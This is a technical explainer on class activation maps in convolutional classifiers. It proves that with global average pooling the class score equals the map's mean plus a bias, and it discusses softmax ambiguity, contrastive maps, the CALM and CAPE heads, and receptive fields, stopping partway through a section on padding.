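# Class activation maps and the exact sum over positions in global-average-pooled networks

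## Convolutional classifiers, global average pooling and heatmaps

A class activation map is a heatmap over an image that shows which parts of the image raised a neural network's score for one class, such as "train" or "dog". The network is an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the map for convolutional networks that finish by averaging over the image and then taking one weighted sum per class. In those networks, the class score equals the average of the map's values plus a constant. Later methods, the best known being Grad-CAM, produce similar maps for networks that finish differently, where this equality generally fails. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026)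 counts these maps among the most widely used visual explanations of neural networks. People use them to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, so it matters a lot whether the highlighted regions are the ones the network used.

### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50 is a good example. It is one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained their networks on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1000 classes. The labels don't include the object's position in the photograph.

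The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides 64 filters across it. Each filter is a block of weights, set during training, that covers 7 × 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge at a certain angle. The results from one filter form a grid, called a feature map or channel. Because these filters move two pixels at a time, each grid measures 112 × 112.

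Later layers treat the stack of feature maps as a new image and run filters over it. Between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, a stack of convolutions would reduce to a single weighted sum. In ResNet-50 the grid shrinks to 56 × 56, then 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2048. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, describes how channels usually become more selective for high-level patterns as spatial detail is lost. One channel in the last layer might respond to wheels, for example, and another to fur.

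The last grid has 49 positions, each holding 2048 numbers, one per channel. Each position lines up with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in the photograph, but pixels outside that patch also influence its numbers. The part of the input that can influence a position is its receptive field, which Norris and Sim (2019) study in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) explain in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that an output of two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters depends on a 5 × 5 region, and an output of three layers depends on a 7 × 7 region. The receptive field grows faster when the grid shrinks, because one step on a coarse grid spans many pixels. By the last layer of ResNet-50, the receptive field is wider than the whole photograph.

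ResNet-50 then turns the 49 × 2048 numbers into 1000 class scores in two steps. Global average pooling first replaces each feature map with its mean over the 49 positions, which leaves 2048 numbers. A linear layer then computes a score, or logit, for each class. It multiplies each mean by a weight specific to that class, adds the products, and adds a bias, which is a constant that depends on the class but not on the image.

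Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the middle score drops to 1, the leading class climbs to 96.5%, although its own score has not moved. This is one reason to explain the score and leave the probability alone: a change in probability can come entirely from a rival class.

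The gradient of a class score with respect to some number inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. When only a single linear layer separates the number from the score, the gradient is the number's weight in that layer, which is the same for every image. When several layers with ReLUs separate them, the gradient can differ from one image to the next.

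### Three endings

Networks with very similar convolutional layers can have quite different final layers, and these determine what can be proved about a heatmap. Draelos and Carin (2020) sort classifiers by their final layers in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

Older convolutional classifiers usually ended with several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. The VGG networks of Simonyan and Zisserman have three, with 4096, 4096 and 1000 units. The first takes in all 25,088 numbers from a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels, and ReLUs follow the first two. Once a ReLU has been applied to a mixture of positions, there is no obvious way to split the score into one share per position. For example, suppose the score is ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* come from two positions and both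 equal 1. The score is 1, and setting either *a* or *b* to zero reduces it to 0. Each position seems to account for the entire score, so the two shares add up to twice the score.

A flattened linear head avoids this by laying the last grid out as one list and applying a single linear layer, so every position of every channel has its own weight for each class. Wheels can then count towards "train" at the bottom of the frame and against it at the top. The score is still a plain sum, so each position makes a definite contribution to it. For their experiments, Draelos and Carin modified two standard designs that normally pool, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, to use this head.

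ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and a linear layer. The linear layer has one weight per channel and class, shared across all positions, so wheels count the same wherever they appear. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples of this design, and Karjauv finds it widely used in modern classifiers, including some that replace convolutions with transformer layers.

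The endings also differ greatly in size. The table compares them on VGG's last grid, with 1000 classes. The first row is the real 16-layer VGG network. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, gives its parameter count layer by layer. The other two rows come from multiplying out the weights and adding 1000 biases.

| Ending on a 7 × 7 grid of 512 channels | What one class weight multiplies | Parameters in the ending |
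|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | A unit that already mixes all positions | 123,642,856 |
| Flattened linear head | One channel at one position | 25,089,000 |
| Pooled linear head | One channel's mean over all positions | 513,000 |

### Where global average pooling came from

Min Lin, Qiang Chen and Shuicheng Yan proposed global average pooling in *Network In Network* (2013), mainly to get rid of the fully connected layers rather than to explain classifiers. *Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017) reports that the two hidden fully connected layers hold 119.5 million of the 138.4 million parameters in VGG, and 54.5 million of 62.4 million in AlexNet, an earlier network. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the first fully connected layer's weight matrix takes up almost 400 megabytes of memory even in a small VGG model.

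So many free weights also make overfitting more likely, where a network fits accidents of its training images and then does worse on new ones. Averaging has no weights to fit, but it discards the arrangement of features across the image. Lin, Chen and Yan compensated by inserting 1 × 1 convolutions before the averaging. These are small nonlinear computations that combine the channels at one position without using its neighbours. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, pooling would not have worked well without them. Lin, Chen and Yan remarked that the pooled ending was easier to interpret than fully connected layers, but they argued for it mostly as a way to reduce overfitting.

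Zhou and colleagues took up this neglected advantage two years later. Earlier work had shown that units in convolutional layers respond to objects at particular places, even in networks trained without location labels, and that fully connected layers lose this information. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG with global average pooling and one linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. They also removed some late layers from GoogLeNet so that its last grid had 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7. To draw the map for a class, they multiplied each feature map by its weight for that class, added the weighted maps, and enlarged the sum to the size of the photograph.

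These changes to the networks reduced accuracy somewhat. For VGG, the share of validation images whose correct label was missing from the top five guesses rose from 11.4% to 12.2%. For AlexNet, it rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, though adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 20.9%. Anyone who wants this kind of map for a network with a different ending has to modify and retrain it, accepting some loss of accuracy, or use a method that leaves the network unchanged. Grad-CAM is popular largely because it requires no such changes.

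### What a heatmap claims

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, and that claim can be wrong. They wrote about language models, but their account of heatmaps also applies to images.

People can use a class activation map to make two different claims. The first is that a position in the last grid contributed a certain amount to the class score, which arithmetic can establish in a network with a pooled linear head. The second is that the evidence lies in the pixels under the bright patch. They move from the first claim to the second when they enlarge a 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 map and lay it over the photograph. The arithmetic doesn't establish the second claim, because receptive fields reach far beyond the patches that the positions line up with. Neither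 claim identifies what the network responded to at a given place. A bright patch over some wheels could reflect a response to their shape, their colour or the shadow beneath them.

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Draelos and Carin argue that if a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct explanation should highlight the tracks, even though that looks strange. A map that highlighted the locomotive instead would convince almost any viewer but would be unfaithful. It would also hide the fault that the viewer was presumably looking for, which is that the classifier will mistake an empty stretch of railway for a train.

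Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition that identified trains by rails, boats by water, and horses by a copyright watermark that the organisers had overlooked for years. In the boat images analysed in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), water counted strongly in favour of "boat", while distant sails and motor boats counted against it. The classifier was an older, non-convolutional type, but convolutional networks train on the same kind of photographs, and nothing in their design prevents them from learning similar shortcuts.

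Asking people whether a map looks right therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people could not judge faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model decided would have no use for the explanation. They are also wary of measuring whether explanations help users. They imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would do better at their task, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

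There is less agreement on how to establish faithfulness. Draelos and Carin accept only a mathematical proof. Jacovi and Goldberg distrust claims that a model is interpretable by design and want them tested like any other claim. They also think practically every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. Both demands are partly justified for class activation maps, because the proof covers only the steps from the last grid onward, and the steps from the pixels to that grid must be tested by experiment.

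Proofs and experiments establish different things about a map. Proofs show when its values add up to the class score. Occlusion experiments, which cover part of an image, can measure how much a position depends on the pixels beneath it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, so one can check whether a map highlights pixels that cannot have affected the output. Randomisation tests scramble a network's weights or its training labels to see whether the map changes. Deletion and insertion tests, which Eshghi and colleagues list among the field's standard measures, remove or restore the highlighted pixels and track the network's output. Comparisons with object outlines or human annotations measure whether a map highlights the regions people expect.

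## Proof that the class score is an exact sum over positions

A class score equals the mean of its class activation map plus a bias. The proof uses only the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication. It does not depend on how the earlier layers produced the feature maps, so the equality holds for every image and every setting of the weights, apart from rounding errors.

### Swapping the two sums

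Suppose the last grid has $N$ positions and $K$ channels, and let $A_k(i)$ be the number that channel $k$ holds at position $i$. In ResNet-50, $N$ is 49 and $K$ is 2048. Let $w_k^c$ be the linear layer's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias for that class. The pooled linear head then computes

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_k(i) \right).$$

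The weight is the same at every position, so it can move inside the inner sum:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k^c A_k(i).$$

The double sum is a finite list of $K \times N$ products. Adding them channel by channel gives the same total as adding them position by position, so the two sums can change places:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c A_k(i).$$

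The inner sum now involves a single position. It is the value of the class activation map there, $M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$, and therefore

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_c(i).$$

Each position contributes $M_c(i)/N$ to the score. Setting all the channels to zero at only that position lowers the score by exactly this amount, regardless of the values at the other positions. The contributions therefore add up to the score, rather than to twice the score as in the earlier example where a ReLU followed a mixture of two positions.

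A grid with four positions and two channels is small enough to check by hand:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both channels have a mean of 2. Let class $c$ have weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 1. The network computes its score as 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 + 1 = 5. The map's top-left value is 3 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 12, its bottom-left value is 3 × 0 − 1 × 4 = −4, and both values on the right are 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4:

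$$M_c = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean of these four numbers is 4, and adding the bias gives 5 again. The top-left position contributed 3 to the score, each position on the right contributed 1, and the bottom-left position contributed −1.

A rival class $d$ has weights 1 and 2 and no bias. Its map is

$$M_d = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 8 & 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a mean of 6, so its score is 6. The network prefers $d$, even though the largest value in either map belongs to $c$.

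### Sums, means and the bias

Zhou and colleagues write the identity without the division by $N$. They describe the pooling step as a spatial average, but their formula for it is a plain sum over positions, so the map's values add up to the score. To produce the same score, a network that adds needs weights $N$ times smaller than one that averages. With weights of 3/4 and −1/4, each value in the map for $c$ would be a quarter as large, and the values would add up to 4. After rescaling for display, the two heatmaps look the same. The difference matters only to someone who uses the values themselves. For example, the 49 map values from a ResNet-50, which averages, add up to 49 times the score without its bias.

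"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" sets the bias to zero and reports that this made little or no difference to accuracy. Most networks keep the bias, and it can affect a close decision. If $c$ and $d$ are the only classes and score 5 and 6, softmax gives $c$ a probability of 26.9%. Without its bias of 1, $c$ would score 4 and its probability would drop to 11.9%.

The bias is the score the network would give if every channel were zero everywhere, so it doesn't belong to any part of the image. Karjauv nevertheless adds it at each position, which makes the mean of the map equal to the score. The map for $c$ then has 13 and 5 in its top row and −3 and 5 in its bottom row. Adding the bias doesn't change the differences between positions, but it does change which values are negative.

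### Reading out every class at once

Because the order of the sums doesn't matter, the network can apply the linear layer at every position first and average afterwards without changing the class scores. Applying the same linear layer separately at every position is a 1 × 1 convolution, and its output is a grid of local scores for each class. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) arranges its classifiers in this order. For ResNet-50, this order produces 49,000 local scores instead of 1,000 image-level ones and requires about 100 million multiplications in the final layer instead of 2 million, but a single pass produces the class activation maps of all 1,000 classes.

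Karjauv uses these grids to see which class leads at each position without choosing a class beforehand. In the example, with the biases included, $c$ leads $d$ by 13 to 4 in the top-left cell, while $d$ leads in the other three cells and is the image-level answer.

Averaging can hide the correct class even when it scores highest in some cells. Karjauv tried the readout on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually get wrong. ResNet-50's top answer was correct for 7.2% of them, but the correct class scored highest in at least one cell for 38.9%. The second measure gives the network 49 chances to be right, one per cell, so the gap overstates how much a better pooling rule could improve accuracy.

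A cleaner comparison used artificial images, each containing three to five geometric shapes from 20 classes. The training label named one of the shapes in the image, picked at random. A network that recognised every shape could only guess which one the label named, and would be right about 26% of the time. A ResNet-18 reached about that accuracy, but in cells that overlapped a shape, its highest-scoring class matched a shape in that cell 94% of the time.

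The identity holds even if the positions are not independent of each other. Interpreting a cell's highest-scoring class as a classification of the image patch beneath it requires independence, which Karjauv adopts only as a working assumption because receptive fields overlap.

### Conditions on the pooling and the head

Any weighted sum of class scores inherits the identity. The most useful case is the difference between two scores:

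$$S_c - S_d = (b_c - b_d) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl( M_c(i) - M_d(i) \bigr).$$

In the example, the difference map is

$$M_c - M_d = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -12 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its mean is −2 and the biases differ by 1, so the total is −1, which equals 5 − 6. The top-left cell favours $c$, but the bottom-left cell favours the other class by more.

Global max pooling passes on only the largest value in each channel. Both channels in the example peak at 4, so the score for $c$ would be 3 × 4 − 1 × 4 + 1 = 9, which the ordinary map doesn't add up to. *Viraliency* (Alameda-Pineda, Pilzer and colleagues, 2017), a study of which images spread on social networks, gives a map for this kind of pooling. It keeps each channel's value at its peak and replaces the rest with zeros. For $c$ it holds 12 and −4 in the left column and zeros in the right, and these add up to 8, the score without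 its bias. The sum is still exact, but only the peaks contribute to it. Raising any other value has no effect on the score until that value exceeds the peak.

The order of the layers also matters with max pooling. Taking the largest value of the finished map for $c$ and adding the bias gives 13 instead of 9. Zhou and colleagues preferred averaging for a different reason. Every low value reduces the average, so training with average pooling encourages a network to find all the distinctive parts of an object, whereas max pooling encourages it to find one. The choice hardly affected classification. Their version of GoogLeNet misclassified 35.0% of validation images with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling.

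MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, has a layer with a nonlinear function between the pooling and the final linear layer. As in VGG, the nonlinear function acts on values that already combine different positions, so the class score is no longer a sum over positions. One can still apply the layers after pooling to each position separately, but the results no longer average to the score.

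Karjauv measured how this affects the local readout by training two ResNet-18s, one with the usual linear layer and one with three layers in its place. They had similar accuracies, 70.5% and 71.4%. In cells overlapping the object, the top-scoring class was correct 52.8% of the time with the single layer and 16.3% with three. Karjauv suggests that the longer head may rely on combinations of features that form only after pooling. But in a small vision transformer, where positions exchange information throughout the network, the same change lowered the figure only from 49.7% to 47.4%. Losing the exact sum therefore doesn't determine how much the local readout worsens.

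ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, applies layer normalisation between pooling and the linear layer, so the linear layer does not act directly on the pooled features. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* shows this order. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.convnext* uses the same order by default, and its notes attribute it to the official code for classification.

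Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the channel values, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel. The division breaks the identity because the standard deviation depends on the channel values. For example, if two positions hold (4, 0) and (0, 2) in two channels, pooling gives (2, 1), which normalises to (1, −1). Normalising the positions separately gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0).

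Dividing every position by the pooled list's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, forces a sum. The positions then hold (4, −4) and (−2, 2), which average to (1, −1). However, each position's share no longer measures its effect on the result. The second position appears to contribute (−1, 1), yet setting it to zero changes the pooled list to (2, 0), which still normalises to (1, −1). Karjauv includes a ConvNeXt among the networks with pooled linear heads, but with this order of layers its local scores do not average exactly to the class score.

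Other kinds of normalisation keep the sum exact. If the network normalises each position before pooling, we can compute the map from the normalised values. Batch normalisation after pooling also keeps the sum exact once the network is trained, because it scales and shifts each channel by stored constants, which the linear layer can absorb.

Local scores average to the class score, but the same isn't true of probabilities after softmax, as Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *CAPE*. If $c$ and $d$ are the only classes, the local probabilities of $c$ in the example are almost 100% at the top left, almost zero at the bottom left, and 26.9% in both cells on the right. They average to 38.4%, while the network's probability for $c$ is 26.9%. Softmax flattens out at its extremes, so the gap of 11 in favor of $d$ at the bottom left lowers the average hardly more than a moderate gap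 would.

Software usually alters a map before displaying it. Kim and colleagues list two common procedures. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. In the example, clipping the −4 raises the mean of the map for $c$ from 4 to 5, so the values no longer give the score. Dividing each map by its own maximum then makes the brightest cells of $c$ and $d$ look equally strong, although their values were 12 and 8. The second procedure turns the lowest value into 0 even if it was positive, so the top-left cell in the map for $d$ would be black although it added 1 to the score.

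### Many maps for the same probabilities

The exact sum explains a class score, but a softmax classifier outputs probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on one channel changes every class activation map, but it shifts all the scores equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The table shows how the example changes when both classes receive extra weight on channel 2. It lists each map's top row, followed by its bottom row.

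| Added to both weights on channel 2 | Scores of $c$ and $d$ | Probability of $c$ | Map for $c$ | Map for $c$ minus map for $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 6 | 26.9% | 12, 4 / −4, 4 | 8, −2 / −12, −2 |
| 2 | 9 and 10 | 26.9% | 12, 8 / 4, 8 | 8, −2 / −12, −2 |
| 6 | 17 and 18 | 26.9% | 12, 16 / 20, 16 | 8, −2 / −12, −2 |

Adding 2 turns the −4 in the map for $c$ into +4, so a cell that seemed to count against $c$ now seems to count in its favour. Adding 6 moves the brightest cell from the top left to the bottom left. All three versions of the classifier give identical probabilities for any image. The difference map is also the same in all three, because the added weight cancels.

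The same freedom applies to all channels at once. Subtracting the weights of class $c$ from those of every class, including $c$ itself, sets the weights of $c$ to zero. Its map is then zero everywhere for every image, but the probabilities don't change.

In practice, training narrows the choice among equivalent versions of a classifier, because it usually includes a small penalty on large weights. The penalty is smallest for the version whose weights on each channel average zero across the classes. A map from such a network roughly compares the class with the average of all classes. Subtracting the average of all the classes' maps makes this comparison explicit and gives the same result for every row of the table. The comparison still depends on the list of classes. ImageNet, for instance, has 116 breeds of dog, so its average class is already somewhat dog-like.

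The ambiguity comes from softmax. Some classifiers instead compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each label from that label's score alone. Raising all the scores by the same amount would change those probabilities, so a single-class map doesn't have this ambiguity.

### Comparing two classes

The difference map avoids the ambiguity because softmax ties the difference in scores directly to the probabilities:

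$$S_c - S_d = \log \frac{P_c}{P_d}.$$

The map of the difference and the difference in biases therefore account exactly for the log of the ratio between two probabilities. In the example, $\log(0.269/0.731)$ is −1. This requires choosing a specific rival class. No similar sum exists for $c$ against all the other classes together, because their combined probability is not a linear function of the scores.

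Contrasting classes predates the methods that now do it with class activation maps. The review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an earlier add-on that takes the derivative of a loss between the predicted class and another class, and displays the result with Grad-CAM. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to classes that look alike. Its main example is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a bird that resembles the grandala except for the colour of its wings. The ordinary maps for the two species are nearly identical because the blue body raises both scores. Subtracting the grandala's weights from the grosbeak's makes the body fade and the wings stand out. This does not require a photograph of a grandala.

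With a pooled linear head, Finer-CAM gives channel $k$ the weight

$$w_k^c - \gamma\, w_k^d,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At 0 the result is the ordinary map, and at 1 it is the full difference map. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average the comparisons with the three most similar classes. Before clipping, each such map still gives an exact sum, for the quantity $S_c - \gamma S_d$. But only $\gamma = 1$ removes the ambiguity. If both classes gain 2 on channel 2, a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of the addition survives, so at the default setting the map's weight on that channel rises by 0.8. In the example, the right-hand cells rise from 0.4 to 2 while the probabilities stay put.

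The subtraction also has to come before the clipping. Subtracting the clipped map for $d$ from the clipped map for $c$ gives −8 at the bottom left instead of −12, because clipping has already set $c$'s negative contribution there to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps produced noisy results.

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by covering the most highlighted 5% of pixels and measuring the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 with the comparison added. A standard deletion test, which tracks only the target class, showed almost no difference, with scores of 0.079 and 0.076 respectively. The relative drop measures the same contrast between classes that a difference map is designed to highlight, and Zhang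 and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the second-ranked class optimises it directly. Their result is therefore better evidence that the method separates similar classes than that it explains the target class more faithfully in general.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) emphasises that explaining a probability by its gradient also compares classes. With two classes, the gradient of $P_c$ with respect to any feature is $P_c P_d$ times the gradient of $S_c - S_d$. In the example, weighting the channels by this gradient would give the difference map multiplied by 0.197. With more classes, the gradient weights each rival class in proportion to its probability. The resulting map is the same for all equivalent versions of the classifier, but its values don't add up to the probability.

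### Maps that add up to the probability

Kim and colleagues argue that the values in a class activation map are hard to put into words, because they come from before the softmax and are then rescaled in a way that plays no part in the network's computation. They also argue that the map fails several formal requirements for attribution methods, which divide a model's output among parts of its input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) define two of these requirements in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, which is the model's output for some reference input. Implementation invariance means that two models computing the same function receive the same attributions.

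How damaging this is depends on which output the map should explain. Kim and colleagues use the probability, and the map is not complete for that output. Sarpong and Commey use the class score for problems with several classes, and the unclipped map is complete for that score on the last grid. This is because the map's mean is the score minus the bias, and the bias is the score for an all-zero grid. Likewise, the rows of the table describe one function if the output is a probability and three if it is a score.

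In discussing invariance, Kim and colleagues give the example of adding a constant to every class's local scores, and observe that rescaling by the minimum and maximum undoes it. But this doesn't work in general. In the last row of the table, the added weight reverses the order of the cells, and no such rescaling restores the original order.

Their remaining objection concerns sensitivity, the requirement that a part receive zero attribution exactly when changing it would not change the output. Clipping violates this requirement, since the bottom-left cell for $c$ shows zero although it lowered the score. This is a fault in the display, and keeping the negative values fixes it for the class score.

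Kim and colleagues propose to change the network itself. Their alternative, class activation latent mapping or CALM, treats the location $z$ of the evidence as an unknown quantity. One branch of the network computes class probabilities at each position, and another computes how likely each position is to hold the evidence. For an image $x$ and class $y$, CALM multiplies the two and adds up the products:

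$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x).$$

The map consists of the terms of this sum, so its values add up to the probability by construction. If all four positions in the example were equally likely, the map for $c$ would have 25.0% and 6.7% in its top row and 0.0% and 6.7% in its bottom row. These add up to 38.4%, the same result as averaging the local probabilities. The original network gave a probability of 26.9%, so CALM explains a different classifier, which must be trained separately.

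The training labels don't include the location of the evidence, so Kim and colleagues tried two ways of training the network. One directly maximises the probability of the correct class. The other, expectation–maximisation, repeatedly uses the network's current estimate of the location as a training target. With expectation–maximisation, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet and from 72.1% to 70.1% on a set of everyday objects. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it rose from 70.6% to 71.8%, whereas the direct method reduced it to 59.6%.

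Kim and colleagues also used the bird dataset to test the maps. They chose 191 pairs of species that differ in one to three body parts, subtracted one species' map from the other's, and checked whether the result highlighted those parts. CALM scored 34.3% in average precision with expectation–maximisation and 27.3% with direct training, against 29.6% for class activation maps. Because the researchers scaled each class's map to between 0 and 1 before subtracting, the comparison doesn't show how the exact difference map would have done. It also assumes that the classifier relies on the parts that differ, which a classifier using a shortcut would not.

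Chowdhury and colleagues reach a similar design with only one additional parameter. Their head, CAPE, also takes a weighted average of local probabilities, but it derives each position's weight from the local scores averaged over all classes. They train CAPE to imitate the ordinary head, either alongside it or afterwards. This training is essential, because putting the first two rows of the table into CAPE's formula without it gives $c$ a probability of 93.2% for one row and 17.8% for the other, although the original classifier does not distinguish between them.

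Chowdhury and colleagues noticed that CAPE's maps concentrate on what separates a class from similar classes, such as a husky from a malamute, and give less weight to what they share. This made the maps do worse on common tests that show the network only the highlighted regions. They offer a second version that restores the shared regions, but its values no longer add up to the probability.

CALM and CAPE divide a probability among the cells of the last grid, just as a class activation map divides a score. Sums and means don't depend on the order of the cells, so if a layer shuffled the cells just before the final step, every score and probability would stay the same but every map would be scrambled. This is another reason the arithmetic can't locate the evidence in the photograph.

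## Experiments on how far a position depends on the image region beneath it

A class activation map divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last grid, but not among the pixels of the image. The network computes the channel values at each position from a region of the image, and these regions overlap. Suppose an image has three pixels in a row, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and the last grid has two positions, where the map's values are ReLU($p_1 + p_2 - 1$) and ReLU($p_2 + p_3 - 1$). If every pixel equals 1, both values are 1, and without a bias the score is also 1, with each position contributing 0.5. Setting $p_1$ or $p_3$ alone to zero lowers the score by 0.5, while setting $p_2$ alone to zero lowers it by 1. These three drops add up to 2, twice the score.

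Dividing the score among regions of the photograph therefore requires a further assumption. Let $x$ be the whole image and $x_i$ the patch beneath position $i$. The map's value at that position can depend on all of $x$, so we write it as $M_c(i; x)$. The assumption is that

$$M_c(i; x) = m_c(x_i),$$

where $m_c$ is a single function that scores any patch for class $c$. Changing pixels elsewhere would then leave the value as it was, and the class score would be the bias plus the average of separate patch scores. This is the independence that Karjauv adopts as a working assumption. It comes from multiple-instance learning, where a training label describes a whole bag of items and the learner never sees labels for the items themselves.

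### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The receptive field defined earlier is called theoretical, because it includes every pixel that could influence a position, however slightly. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim derive its width $r$ from the width $k_l$ of the filters in each layer and their stride $s_l$, which is how far they move at a time:

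$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

A filter of width 3 widens the field by two steps, and the length of each step in pixels is the product of the earlier strides. In ResNet-50, the first filters and a pooling step produce a field 11 pixels wide. The 3 × 3 filters in the next four stages add 24, 64, 192 and 192 pixels, bringing the width to 483. A photograph 224 pixels wide fits inside the field of each of the 49 positions, including the corners. The 16-layer VGG network has a smaller field of 212 pixels, so a corner position can depend on only about 30% of the photograph. The fields of opposite corners still share a central block of 20 × 20 pixels.

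Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually matter more, because they can reach the position along more paths. For example, if ten layers each add neighbouring pairs of numbers in a row, an output depends on 11 pixels, with 252 paths from the middle pixel but only one from each end. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) defines the effective receptive field as the pixels with a non-negligible influence on the output, measured by the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel.

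A proof for networks without nonlinear functions shows that a pixel's influence on a position falls off roughly as a bell curve from the centre of the position's theoretical receptive field. The width of this curve, the effective receptive field, grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Adding layers therefore makes the effective field a smaller fraction of the theoretical one. The argument extends to ReLUs under simplifying assumptions. In measurements on untrained networks, the effective width grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

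Training enlarges the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network, a relative of ResNet-50, to label every pixel in street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to 150 afterwards, when it covered around 7% of the theoretical area. In a second network, trained to classify photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the effective field didn't fill the image even though the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide.

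This makes the independence assumption more reasonable than it would be if the whole 483-pixel field mattered equally, but a field 150 pixels wide would still span more than four of the 32-pixel patches beneath ResNet-50's cells. Derivatives also describe tiny changes to single pixels, while hiding an object changes thousands of pixels at once. Each outer pixel has little influence, but there are many of them, so small derivatives don't guarantee a small combined effect.

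### Padding reveals location

The assumption also requires identical patches to receive identical scores wherever they appear. The border of zeros that most networks add around each layer's input, called padding, can prevent this, even though convolution applies the same filters across the whole image. Padding keeps the grid from shrinking, but filters at the border overlap the zeros and respond differently, and later layers carry the difference inwards.

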